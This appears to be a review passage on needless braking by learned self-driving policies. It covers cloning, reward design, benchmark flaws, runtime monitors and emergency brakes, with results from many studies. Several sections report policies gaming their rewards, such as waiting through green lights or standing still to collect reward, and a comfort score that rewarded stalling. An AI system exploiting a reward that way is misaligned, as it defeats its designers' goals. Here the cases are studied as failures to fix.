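Researchers can also edit recordings of real traffic, much as Gerstenecker and colleagues edited CARLA scenes. For *CausalAgents* (2022), five people reviewed each scene in a set of Waymo recordings and marked the road users that could affect the Waymo car's driving. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it. Deleting the others should not change a sound model's output. However, the benchmark tests models that forecast how traffic will move, and a changed forecast does not always make a car brake.

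The newest evidence concerns vision-language models, which take in video and answer in words. Developers hope that a model which reasons about causes before it acts will be less prone to causal confusion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested this with five such models and real accident videos. Oh and Lee trained two versions of each model. Both versions described the scene and then chose to stop, slow down or keep going, but one first had to write out what would have prevented the accident.

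Writing out the reasoning made the models more inclined to stop. In one model with three billion parameters, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% on clips where the car should stop, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% on clips where it should keep going. The errors on the second group were needless decisions to stop or slow down. All five models got worse at recognising when to keep going, by 0.5 to 15.9 percentage points. Oh and Lee trained two of the models further with reinforcement learning, but this did not remove the shift towards stopping.

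Some of this caution came from faulty perception. The same model also became worse at recognising that no accident had happened, with correct answers falling from 49.4% to 32.6%, so it was sometimes responding to accidents that had not occurred. But Oh and Lee also hid objects in the videos. Hiding an irrelevant object changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding the one that caused the accident, whereas people changed their decisions only when the cause was hidden. The models answered questions about clips and did not control a car, so it is unknown how often this would lead to braking on the road.

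## Experiments that change the demonstrations or the training

Developers can also try to reduce needless stops by changing what the policy learns from. Some have altered recordings of human driving, and others have changed how a simulated expert drives. A newer approach lets the policy practise in a simulator and learn from the consequences of its actions.

### Synthetic mistakes and extra penalties

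In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of Waymo trained a policy on about 26 million examples of human driving, equal to 60 days at the wheel. Its input was a top-down picture of the road, the route and the boxes that perception software had drawn around other road users. With plain cloning, the policy would hit a car parked on a narrow street or get stuck behind it, even where there was room to pass.

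Good drivers rarely need to recover from a mistake, so Bansal and colleagues created examples of recovery. They took a recorded stretch of driving, shifted the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path from the original start through the altered point to the original end. They weighted each of these examples a tenth as much as a real one so that the policy would not learn to weave.

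Some of these paths ran into other cars or off the road. The team kept them and added losses that penalise such outcomes. The collision loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k(x,y)\, O_k(x,y)$$

where $B_k$ is the network's estimate that its own car will cover a given pixel at future step $k$, $O_k$ is 1 where another road user will be and 0 elsewhere, and $WH$ is the number of pixels. A second loss does the same for everything that is not road. In the final version, the team also switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples, which they call imitation dropout.

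In tests, the final version tended to be too aggressive rather than too timid, even though these penalties could have made it timid, since a car that stops short of every object overlaps with none of them. Bansal and colleagues compared five versions in 20 variations of each situation. With a parked car at the roadside, the other four versions each hit it about half the time, and the plain version also got stuck behind it in some runs. The final version steered round the parked car but hit it in 10% of runs, some of which may have started too fast for any driver to avoid it. Behind a slow-moving car, some versions braked to a standstill and stayed there. The final version twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

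This study counted one kind of false positive response, getting stuck, though only in staged situations and small numbers. It also tested directly whether the final policy stops without a reason. The team ran 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign in the input, and another 20 with and without other vehicles, and the policy behaved correctly every time. Zero needless stops in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The team did not run this test on the other four versions, so the results do not show which change helped.

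Bansal and colleagues took two measures aimed more directly at needless stopping. They hid the car's past positions in half of the examples, because a policy can otherwise learn to stop at a stop sign only if it is already slowing down. They also removed long stretches of standing still from the recordings, which should weaken the inertia problem. All five versions had both measures, so the study does not show their effect. Dropping past frames hardly helped in Wen and colleagues' tests.

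The collision loss may teach a policy to avoid ghosts that plain cloning would have taught it to ignore, though Bansal and colleagues did not test this. The loss takes its boxes from perception software, so a ghost in the recordings counts as a real object. The human drove through it, and the imitation losses train the policy to do the same, but the collision loss penalises doing so. In the half of the examples without imitation losses, only the penalty remains.

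Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, added similar penalties to a policy that follows another car on the highway. The loss rises steeply if the planned path crosses a lane line or reaches the car ahead. In simulation, a policy trained by plain cloning drifted out of its lane after a few seconds, while the policy with penalties stayed in it. Their safety test checked only whether the car left its lane or came within a second of a collision, so a policy that braked needlessly would have passed.

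Acerbo and colleagues also removed the moments when another vehicle cut in, because the radar switched to the nearer car and the car ahead appeared to brake impossibly hard. This makes the training data cleaner, but it leaves the policy with no examples of a driver staying calm when the sensor readings are impossible.

### An expert that reacts only to what the camera shows

A privileged expert can brake for road users that the learner's camera misses. It can also drive past a crossing car with a metre to spare because it has that car's exact speed. To correct both problems, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (*LEAD*, 2025) rewrote PDM-Lite, the rule-based CARLA expert that Gerstenecker and colleagues also used.

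The new expert ignores road users outside the learner's camera view, adjusting for their size, the weather and the time of day. It obeys only traffic lights that the camera can capture. Because the learner receives no speed limit, the expert drives no faster than the nearby traffic, even if the limit is higher. It also slows at night and in heavy rain, and brakes for visible hazards nearby instead of waiting for a predicted collision. When it turns across the path of oncoming cars, it treats them as larger than they are.

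Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same network, TransFuser++, on equally large datasets from the old and new experts.

| Training data | Driving score, Longest6 v2 | Driving score, Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 83.56 ± 0.32 |
| Expert limited to visible information | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |

The scores are averages over three trained networks, and both gains are well above the variation between networks. The gain is larger on Longest6 v2, probably because its routes are about 2 kilometres long, compared with about 150 metres in Bench2Drive, and each infraction multiplies the score by a further penalty.

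The changes to the expert have opposite effects on needless braking. Hiding invisible road users from the expert removes braking that nothing in the learner's images accounts for. Making the expert brake for nearby visible hazards adds some braking that is not strictly necessary by the simulator's exact record, but the learner can connect it to something in its images. The resulting policy may slow down more often but for better reasons. Nguyen and colleagues did not train a network with only one of these changes, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

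They did not measure needless braking separately either. They counted eight kinds of infraction per 100 kilometres, including "vehicle blocked", where the car stays stuck. That count includes both cars that stop for no reason and cars that have become wedged, but it misses cars that brake hard and then drive on. Any reduction in false positive responses is therefore inferred from the overall score.

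The driving score is also unreliable here. Nguyen and colleagues note that on long routes a car can score higher by stopping early. For example, if each infraction multiplies the score by 0.6, a car that finishes its route with three infractions scores 22, while a car that commits one infraction and then stops for good halfway scores 30.

The new expert may have become a little hesitant itself. On Longest6 v2 it matched the old expert's driving score of 73 but completed 93% of the route instead of 100%. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the difference, and it may have causes other than excessive caution. On Bench2Drive the new expert did better, finishing 96.6% of routes without an infraction, compared with 92.3% for the old one.

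Even with better demonstrations, the network still steered sharply towards the next point on its route if that point lay in a neighbouring lane, regardless of the traffic there. Nguyen and colleagues removed a small sub-network that gave this misleading cue too much influence, and supplied the network with the previous and following points as well. These changes raised the scores further, to 42.13 on Longest6 v2 and 89.29 on Bench2Drive.

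### What a reward has to price

Unlike cloning, reinforcement learning can account for how bad each mistake is. After each step in the simulator, the policy receives a number called the reward, and it learns to increase the total.

Even when a policy has learned perfectly, how readily it stops depends on the collision penalty. Suppose each metre of progress earns 1 point and a needless stop loses the car 50 metres. With a collision penalty of 4,950 points, the threshold derived earlier is $50/(50+4{,}950)$, so stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of a real obstacle is above 1%. With a penalty of only 50 points, the threshold rises to 50% and the car drives recklessly. With a penalty of 499,950 points, it falls to 0.01% and the car stops for almost any doubtful detection.

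On a real road, a needless stop loses distance, jolts the passengers and may lead another driver to hit the car from behind. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) stress in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that leaving an outcome out of the reward amounts to indifference towards it. If the reward has no term for hard braking and the simulated drivers behind always stop in time, training penalises braking too little.

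Knox and colleagues checked nine published reward functions by comparing a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total. For example, if a reward function gave 1 point per metre and deducted 100 for a crash, a car that crashed halfway through a 1,000-metre trip would score 400, while the parked car would score 0.

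Raising the penalty to 600 reverses the order but does not make the reward safe. The crash now totals −100 and a completed trip 1,000, so driving beats staying parked as long as more than one trip in eleven succeeds. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for all nine rewards. Even the strictest would have favoured driving with about 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

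A severe penalty can cause the opposite error. An untrained policy crashes often, so its best option at first is not to move, and it may never learn to do anything else. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the policy improves. Cloning is an obvious way to get such a starting policy.

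### Imitation with a safety reward

Waymo researchers combined the two methods from the start. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They trained a policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first part is the expected reward, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 so that later rewards count less. The second part is ordinary cloning on the recordings $D$, weighted by $\lambda$. Both parts guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover, but elsewhere the policy depends mainly on the reward.

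The reward consists of two penalties, one that begins when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle and one that begins when it comes within a metre of the road edge. It has no term for progress, so only the cloning term discourages the car from stopping.

The table shows the results after training on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is a segment in which the car collides or leaves the road. Distance is relative to the distance the human driver covered. Closed-loop imitation trains the policy in the simulator to match the recorded driving, without a safety reward.

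| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.06% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.57% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.05% |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.63% |

The car trained with reinforcement learning alone drove timidly, covering 29% less distance than the human, yet it had the most failures on ordinary segments. Adding reinforcement learning to cloning more than halved the failures on the hardest segments, but the car covered about 12% less distance than the human, compared with 2% less for cloning alone. Some of that loss may be sensible caution. Lu and colleagues did not count needless stops, so distance is only an indirect measure of them.

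The choice of training segments also seems to matter. The car covered 95% of the human's distance when the combined method trained on all segments, 88% when it trained on the hardest 10%, and 75% when it trained on the hardest 1%. Both imitation methods show a smaller decline. This fits the earlier point about base rates, since a policy that practises mostly on dangerous situations may come to act as though danger were common. But the combined method's results varied widely between training runs, by 17 percentage points for the hardest 1%, so the trend is only suggestive.

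Lu and colleagues found that a small progress reward significantly increased progress without a major loss of safety, while a large one made performance worse.

They also sampled 40 failures each from the combined method and closed-loop imitation and sorted them by type. In 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's, another vehicle ran into the car because the car had departed from the recorded drive. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and cannot react. In one example, the policy trained by reinforcement learning alone slows down in an intersection and the car behind hits it.

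In this kind of traffic, even mild needless braking can cause a crash if a recorded car is close behind, but Lu and colleagues' basic reward does not penalise the same braking when no car is behind.

### Rewards that taught cars to wait

A more elaborate reward can create its own false positives. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained policies in CARLA with the reward from Roach, an earlier system. This reward adds up points for having the right speed, position and heading. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a waiting car gets points at every step. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but the final policy still slowed down when it approached a green light.

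The reward also made training fragile. With 256 examples per training update, the policy reached a driving score of 34. Using 1,024 examples should give a more reliable estimate of how to improve, but the score fell to 2 because the policy had learned to stay still on many routes. A stationary car in the right place, facing the right way, already received most of the available reward.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with

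$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_t$ is 1 unless the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit, in which case it is lower. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and costs a further $T = 1$. The whole route is worth 100 points however long it takes, so waiting earns nothing. With 1,024 examples per update this reward gave a driving score of 38, and after 300 million simulation steps on a revised set-up, 64.

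Jaeger and colleagues include no explicit penalty for delay in the reward and rely on the discount factor to create urgency. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows how strongly the car's behaviour can then depend on that factor. Suppose the car could stop for a doubtful object, delaying the rest of the route by $k$ steps. Stopping multiplies the value of the remaining route by $\gamma^k$. Driving on keeps the full value if the object is a ghost and loses nearly all of it if the object is real. Stopping is therefore better when the probability that the object is real exceeds about $1-\gamma^k$. For a delay of 50 steps, this threshold is 39% with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 5% with $\gamma = 0.999$. Engineers usually choose the discount factor to make learning stable, but it can also make the car stop too rarely or too often.

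CARLA records an infraction when a car fails to keep up a minimum speed, which is the closest any of these studies comes to counting excessive caution on ordinary routes. The rate was 1.71 for Jaeger and colleagues' policy, 7.12 for Roach, 7.67 for PDM-Lite, and 3.18 for PlanT, an imitation policy that had learned from PDM-Lite. The infraction covers both steady slow driving and needless stops, so these rates do not separate the two.

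Reinforcement learning beat imitation only slightly in this test. PlanT's driving score was 2 points lower than the new policy's, but it completed 96% of the route on average, against 82% for the new policy. Both policies received the exact positions of other road users, so the experiment concerns misleading rewards and cues and does not show how either policy would respond to a ghost.

On nuPlan, the difference was clearer only when other cars could react. In reactive traffic, the new policy completed 91.3% of the route, compared with 77.2% and 85.9% for two imitation planners. With replayed traffic, the new policy completed 94.4%, and the imitation planners completed 90.7% and 94.2%. The imitation planners may have become hesitant around cars that responded to them, but the reason they covered less ground can't be determined from the scores.

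Jaeger and colleagues adapted the reward for nuPlan because each simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car has finished its route. They added a constant bonus for every step without a serious infraction. A parked car would also collect it, so the bonus has to be small compared with the reward for progress.

Work on other systems also supports rewarding progress. *PerlAD* (2026) tested combinations of rewards for avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, making progress and staying near a reference path, and reported the best driving when the progress reward was included.

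### Practising in reconstructed streets

Camera-based policies are harder to train this way, because the simulator has to render new images at every step. NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator does this by reconstructing recorded streets in three dimensions, so that the view changes with the car's path. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) limited the amount of rendering by training a teacher separately, using reinforcement learning in a fast simulator that supplies maps and boxes instead of images. The camera policy then drove in AlpaSim, and the teacher showed how it would have continued from each situation the policy reached, which makes this a form of DAgger with a learned expert. In a simpler setting without cameras, the method matched direct reinforcement learning with about a thousandth as many simulator interactions.

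The teacher's reward is

$$r_t = I_{\text{lane}}\,\Delta RC_t + w_g I_{\text{goal}} - w_c I_{\text{coll}} - w_o I_{\text{off}}$$

Each $I$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and each $w$ is a weight. The first term rewards new progress along the route while the car is properly in its lane. The second is a small, repeated bonus for reaching the place where the human driver was a fixed time later. The last two penalise collisions and leaving the road. A needless stop delays the car's progress and makes it miss some of the bonuses, but no term penalises the hard braking itself.

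Da Col and colleagues raised the scene score of LTFv6, a camera-only network related to Nguyen and colleagues', from 26.5% to 41.8%, and that of VaVAM, a video-based policy, from 3.9% to 37.1%. When the policies were instead given more cloning on the same scenes, LTFv6's score fell to 12.8%, although VaVAM's improved.

But LTFv6's at-fault collisions also rose, from 10.2% of scenes to 23.4%, even though the distance between infractions nearly doubled. The original policy may often have failed in some other way before it met any traffic. For VaVAM, collisions fell from 18.6% to 13.5%. The main results cover collisions, road departures and progress, so any change in needless braking can again only be inferred.

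Other systems apply reinforcement learning to the camera policy itself. In *CLEAR* (2026), a second policy learns to correct the path and target speed that a pretrained model proposes, so the reward affects braking as well as steering. In *Lao Siji* (2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues deliberately trained only the steering.

Gao and colleagues started from openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that people use on real roads. It can follow a lane and a car ahead, but it has no route input. In closed-loop simulation, its planned speed tended to drop until the car stalled. In HUGSIM, another simulator built from real streets, openpilot completed only 21.7% of its routes on average, yet it had the best collision score of the seven systems tested. Gao and colleagues point out that the stalling inflated that score.

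Their training addressed the stalling in two ways. A teacher with access to the map supplied corrected paths for situations the policy had reached. If the policy had fallen behind with nothing to yield to, the correction restored the speed of the human driver or of the surrounding traffic, and no correction lowered the speed. The team also added a penalty for planning to pass within 0.3 metres of a road edge or another road user. This penalty could adjust the plan only sideways, so the policy could reduce it by steering but not by slowing down. In *ChauffeurNet*, by contrast, stopping short of an object also lowers the collision loss.

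After training, the AlpaSim score rose from 0.377 to 0.907 out of 1. In HUGSIM, average route completion rose from 21.7% to 53.5%, while the no-collision score fell from 0.819 to 0.771. Gao and colleagues did not count stalls or needless stops, but they observed that the original model stalled short of the goal. Together with the rise in route completion, this is fairly good evidence that the trained policy makes fewer needless stops.

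The AlpaSim score alone would be weaker evidence. A car gets full marks if it covers 80% of the human's distance without a serious failure. If the human drove 200 metres, a car travelling at 10 metres per second could stop needlessly for four seconds and still get full marks. The score also doesn't account for traffic lights. When Gao and colleagues made the car stop exactly where the human had, and for exactly as long, the score did not measurably improve, and if the car started late, a replayed car could hit it from behind.

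The policy still depends on separate braking rules. Software from openpilot estimates the position and speed of the car ahead, and a hand-written rule limits the vehicle's speed accordingly. Without that limit, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76 in 433 scenes. If the software detected a car that wasn't there, the rule could slow the vehicle no matter how well the policy had learned to keep going.

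The remaining collisions suggest that the fix for stalling may have overcorrected slightly. Over three training runs, the car caused 44 front collisions, many of them with crossing traffic or standing vehicles. The human driver's timing is known for 35 of these, and in 31 the policy reached the spot earlier than the human had, typically by two seconds. Gao and colleagues suspect two causes, the rule that restores lost speed and a minimum speed in the control software, but they did not remove either one separately to check.

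## Tests of benchmarks, monitors and emergency brakes

Few benchmarks count needless braking, so most of the studies above had to infer it from the distance a car covered or its overall score. A collision count misses a car that stops for no reason and then drives on, unless another vehicle hits it from behind. Route completion reflects a stop only if the car never starts again or runs out of time. A comfort score looks more promising because hard braking is unpleasant whether or not it was necessary.

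### A comfort score that favoured standing still

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that the comfort score of the Bench2Drive benchmark mostly measured how long a car stood still. The benchmark cuts each drive into one-second segments and compares six quantities, such as acceleration and jerk, with limits based on human driving. A segment counts as comfortable if every frame stays within all the limits, so a stationary car always passes. A moving car nearly always failed because of programming errors. The code assumed ten frames a second, although the CARLA simulator records twenty, which doubled the measured jerk. It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too high.

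A car that drives for a minute, stalls, and stands still for another minute before the benchmark ends the run could score about 50% for comfort, all of it earned while stationary. Across eight driving systems, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary. VAD stood still 48% of the time and had the highest comfort score, 45.95, but the second-lowest driving score, 46.18. SparseDriveV2 stood still 7% of the time and scored only 7.75 for comfort, although its driving score was 87.17.

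Correcting the errors reduced the correlation to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 sections of equal length, instead of dividing the drive into seconds, so that standing still added nothing to the score. The correlation fell to 0.06.

The new score no longer rewards needless stops, but it hardly penalises them. A gentle stop on an empty road does not lower the score. Braking hard from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared takes 10 metres, so on a 150-metre route it counts against the car in about seven of the 100 sections, however long the car then stands there.

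A useful measure has to separate needless stops from those that traffic and red lights require. Time spent stationary includes both. PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert, stood still for 20% of the time and had the highest driving score of the eight systems, 96.59.

The driving score can also be a poor guide to how well a policy brakes. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested a dummy driver that ignores its sensors, steers towards the next point on the route and holds a constant 5 metres per second, never braking for anything. It scored 48.57, within five points of the widely cited learned policies UniAD (53.42) and VAD (52.37), though ten routes are a small sample.

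The benchmark's default controller may also keep needless swerves out of the results. It sometimes replaces a policy's steering with steering towards the route point, which may cancel unneeded swerves as well as needed ones. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues disabled this override, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed.

### Counting unnecessary hard brakes

A direct count needs a rule for when braking is necessary. *Check Your Blind Spots* takes the rule from a simple braking controller. The controller calculates the deceleration needed to stop short of each object in a corridor 2.4 metres wide and up to 80 metres long, and it brakes hard if that deceleration is at least 3.5 metres per second squared. Without safety margins, a car travelling at 14 metres per second needs that much deceleration to stop for a stationary object 28 metres ahead.

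In the experiment, this controller operated the brakes on 155 Bench2Drive routes that require braking but no swerving. It relied on objects that a detector had found in camera images. The researchers ran each route with three random traffic seeds, for 465 drives in total, and counted the hard brakes that were unnecessary according to the simulator's exact record.

| What the controller received | Unnecessary hard brakes per drive | Required braking missed, per drive | Drives with a preventable collision |
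|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator state | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.2% |
| Detections, image 320 pixels wide | 4.25 | 0.44 | 1.5% |
| Detections, 512 pixels | 3.90 | 0.35 | 1.7% |
| Detections, 960 pixels | 3.97 | 0.33 | 1.1% |
| Detections, full resolution | 4.77 | 0.32 | 1.3% |
| Detections, selective checking | 3.07 | 0.28 | 0.4% |

Sharper images alone did not prevent needless braking, and the full-resolution version braked needlessly more than the coarsest. The study's proposed method, shown in the last row, starts with the coarse image, then uses higher resolution to re-examine the detections that justify the current braking and the spots where an unseen object would change the decision.

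Re-examining the detections that triggered braking seems to matter most for reducing false positives. In nuScenes recordings of real traffic, 71% of the method's braking episodes were at least partly necessary with this check, compared with 37% without it. In Argoverse-HD, another set of recordings, the share was only 44% with the check and 11% without it.

A hand-written rule did the braking in the simulator, so the results do not show how a cloned policy would behave. The distance estimates were also simpler than those the study used on real images. According to the study, the experiment "characterizes braking behavior, not driving safety". Each camera-based version had preventable collisions in only 2 to 8 of the 465 drives, too few to rank the versions by safety.

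Unnecessary braking is zero in the top row by definition, because a controller with exact information brakes by the same rule used to judge it. The count therefore measures braking caused by perception errors and cannot show whether the rule is too cautious. For a cloned policy, the count would also include braking caused by misleading cues, such as the row of parked cars that made Gerstenecker and colleagues' policy slow down. It would still omit gentle slowing and failures to start moving. None of the cloning studies above reports such a count.

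### A monitor for unfamiliar images

A car on the road has no exact record to check its braking against. A runtime monitor instead runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when the policy seems likely to fail. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built one called SelfOracle for policies trained by behavioural cloning. It assumes that such a policy is less reliable when the road looks unlike its training data, and it works as follows:

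1. The developers collect camera images from normal driving.
2. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it has practised only on normal images, it reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly.
3. They measure the reconstruction error $e$ of each normal image, which is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the copy.
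4. They fit a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to these errors. If $F(e)$ is the share of the distribution below $e$ and $\epsilon$ is the false-alarm rate they will accept, the alarm threshold is $\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$.
5. While the car drives, the monitor averages the errors of the last few frames and raises an alarm if the average exceeds $\theta$. The averaging keeps a single odd frame from setting it off.

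In one example, the fitted distribution has shape 15 and rate 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for a 5% false alarm rate and about 0.065 for a 1% rate.

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle with three cloned steering networks on three simulated tracks, adding darkness, rain, snow and fog that the networks had not met in training. The monitor had to predict when the car would crash or leave the road. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds, and an alarm counted as correct only if it came more than four seconds before the failure. These are the results for one of the best autoencoders:

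| Accepted false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms per window, normal conditions | False alarms per window, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The threshold worked as intended in the conditions it was fitted to, but not in bad weather, where a monitor is most useful. At the 5% setting, the monitor raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones in the altered conditions.

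*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) makes the main criticism of SelfOracle, that it has no information about what happens inside the driving network. Rain, for example, makes an image unfamiliar whether or not the policy can cope with it. SelfOracle is also poorly suited to catching needless stops, because a policy with the inertia problem can stand at a green light in perfect weather, and the autoencoder will easily reconstruct that familiar scene.

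### Monitors that read the policy

Newer monitors use the policy's own internal signals. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) recorded the features that three policies compute for other road users, the car's own motion and the map. They trained a small linear model to recognise feature patterns that come before a failure. When they set the threshold so that at most 5% of the frames without an imminent failure raised an alarm, the monitor warned of 50% of failures for DriveTransformer, 73% for UniAD and 71% for VAD. The average warning time was 0.7 to 1.2 seconds, counting missed failures as zero.

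Liang and colleagues define a failure as a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route. A car that stands still for no reason does none of these things, so the monitor never learns to flag it. In principle, developers could train the same model on examples of unnecessary braking, if they could label them reliably.

It is also unclear whether a monitor needs access to the policy's internals. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) compared two monitors that predicted when VAD's planned path would lie far from the recorded one. A monitor that read internal features had an AUROC of 0.868, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success 86.8% of the time. One that used only the car's state, the route command and the planned path had a higher AUROC, 0.924. The planned path shows whether the plan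 includes braking, so a monitor for needless braking could start with that path.

Some policies explain their plans in words, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that compare this stated reasoning with the planned path. Monitors that used lane information raised false alarms on 18 to 38 of 91 safe plans, depending on the version. Those without it raised false alarms on 28 to 44 and flagged only 5 or 6 of the 9 unsafe plans.

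### From frames to alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds modest until one converts it into driving time. Liang and colleagues' simulator runs at 20 frames a second, or 72,000 frames an hour. If hardly any of those frames precede a failure, 5% of them is 3,600 false-positive frames an hour. How many separate alarms this makes depends on how the frames cluster. If each alarm lasts one second, or 20 frames, the driver gets

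$$\frac{72{,}000 \times 0.05}{20} = 180$$

false alarms an hour, one every 20 seconds. If the frames were scattered singly, there would be thousands. When Liang and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance and drove new routes, the rate varied from 2.7% to 6.4% of frames, which makes roughly 100 to 230 one-second alarms an hour.

SelfOracle's alarm rates apply to three-second windows, and an hour contains 1,200 of these. In normal conditions, its 4.6% rate therefore means about 55 alarms an hour, and the 0.2% rate at its stricter setting means two or three. In altered conditions, even the stricter setting gives about 60 alarms an hour.

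Smoothing can keep one doubtful scene from setting off a string of alarms. The monitor in *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checks ten frames a second for situations such as a stopped school bus or an approaching ambulance. It uses hysteresis, meaning the score must cross one threshold to start an alarm and a different, safer one to end it, so small fluctuations near one threshold don't switch the alarm on and off.

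Published rates are hard to compare because their units differ. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that one alarm setting had a false-alarm rate of 5.3% per short interval and 10.0% per longer window, and notes that neither is a rate per hour of driving. *BATON* (2026) reports false alarms per hour for models that predict handovers of control between the driver and the automation in real cars. At one false alarm an hour, the models correctly predicted 0% to 28% of handovers, depending on the model and the task.

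Because failures are rare, most alarms from even a fairly accurate monitor will be false. An hourly rate of false alarms that is tolerable when each one only turns on a dashboard light would be unacceptable if each one made the car brake.

### An emergency brake over a cloned policy

Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, let a monitor control the brakes. Their policy learned from recorded driving and combines a vision-language model with a network that plans acceleration and steering for the next 2.5 seconds. In AlpaSim, the simulator built from real streets, the policy often ran into slower or stationary vehicles. In 64% of its front collisions, the last plan before impact did not slow the car.

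The emergency brake uses a separate detector, which finds road users in the front camera image. Software estimates the distance $d$ to the nearest one within 1.3 metres of the planned path, and the speed $c$ at which the gap is closing. It then calculates the remaining margin $g$ and the deceleration needed:

$$g = d - 2.5 - 0.4\,c, \qquad a_{\text{req}} = \frac{c^2}{2\max(g,\,0.1)}$$

The 2.5 metres are a safety gap and the 0.4 seconds allow for delay. The brake acts if no margin remains or if $a_{\text{req}}$ exceeds 3 metres per second squared. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 12 metres per second, $a_{\text{req}}$ is 2.6 at 35 metres and 3.2 at 30 metres, so the brake comes on between those distances.

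Hiratsuka and colleagues ran the policy with and without the brake in the same 150 scenes. Without the brake, the car caused a collision in 35 scenes. With it, the car still caused a collision in 9 of those 35, was struck from behind by another vehicle in 11, and reached the full score in 9. In the other 6, it left the road or its permitted corridor, or made too little progress.

Another vehicle hit the car from behind in 25 of the 150 scenes, up from 15. The simulator may have caused some of these collisions, since Gao and colleagues saw replayed cars in AlpaSim run into a car that had set off late. But Hiratsuka and colleagues themselves warn that such abrupt braking would be dangerous in real traffic. The benchmark's rules don't count a collision from behind as the car's fault and allow some lost distance without penalty, so they favour a brake that acts too readily.

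Averaging two runs with the emergency brake and two without, the brake raised the score from 0.517 to 0.599 and reduced the number of scenes with at-fault collisions from 34 to 11. However, of the 65 scenes that had a full score without the brake, 9 scored lower with it, including 3 with a new at-fault collision. The brake may not have caused all of these drops, because two runs without it on different hardware also gave different scores in 38 of the 150 scenes.

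### How often the brake acted without need

Hiratsuka and colleagues chose the settings by replaying recorded drives of the policy without the brake and noting when the brake would have come on. They counted an intervention only if it shortened the next second of the planned path by more than 0.3 metres.

| Settings | Front collisions with braking at least 1 second ahead | Incident-free drives with braking | Frames with braking in those drives |
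|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 38 of 41 | 29 of 46 | not reported |
| Version used in the 150 scenes | 29 of 41 | 19 of 62 | 164 |
| Same, but braking only above 4 m/s² | 29 of 41 | 17 of 62 | 127 |
| Same as the row above, with a 1.5-metre gap | 24 of 41 | 15 of 62 | 92 |

The version Hiratsuka and colleagues used would have braked in 31% of the drives in which nothing went wrong. If each drive lasted 20 to 30 seconds, that is at least one needless intervention every 65 to 100 seconds. A further rule, which stops the car from speeding up when it is less than three seconds from an obstacle, affected another 47 frames. These figures are probably optimistic for new roads, because the researchers tuned the settings on the same 150 scenes. The replay is also open-loop, and they did not count needless interventions in the closed-loop runs.

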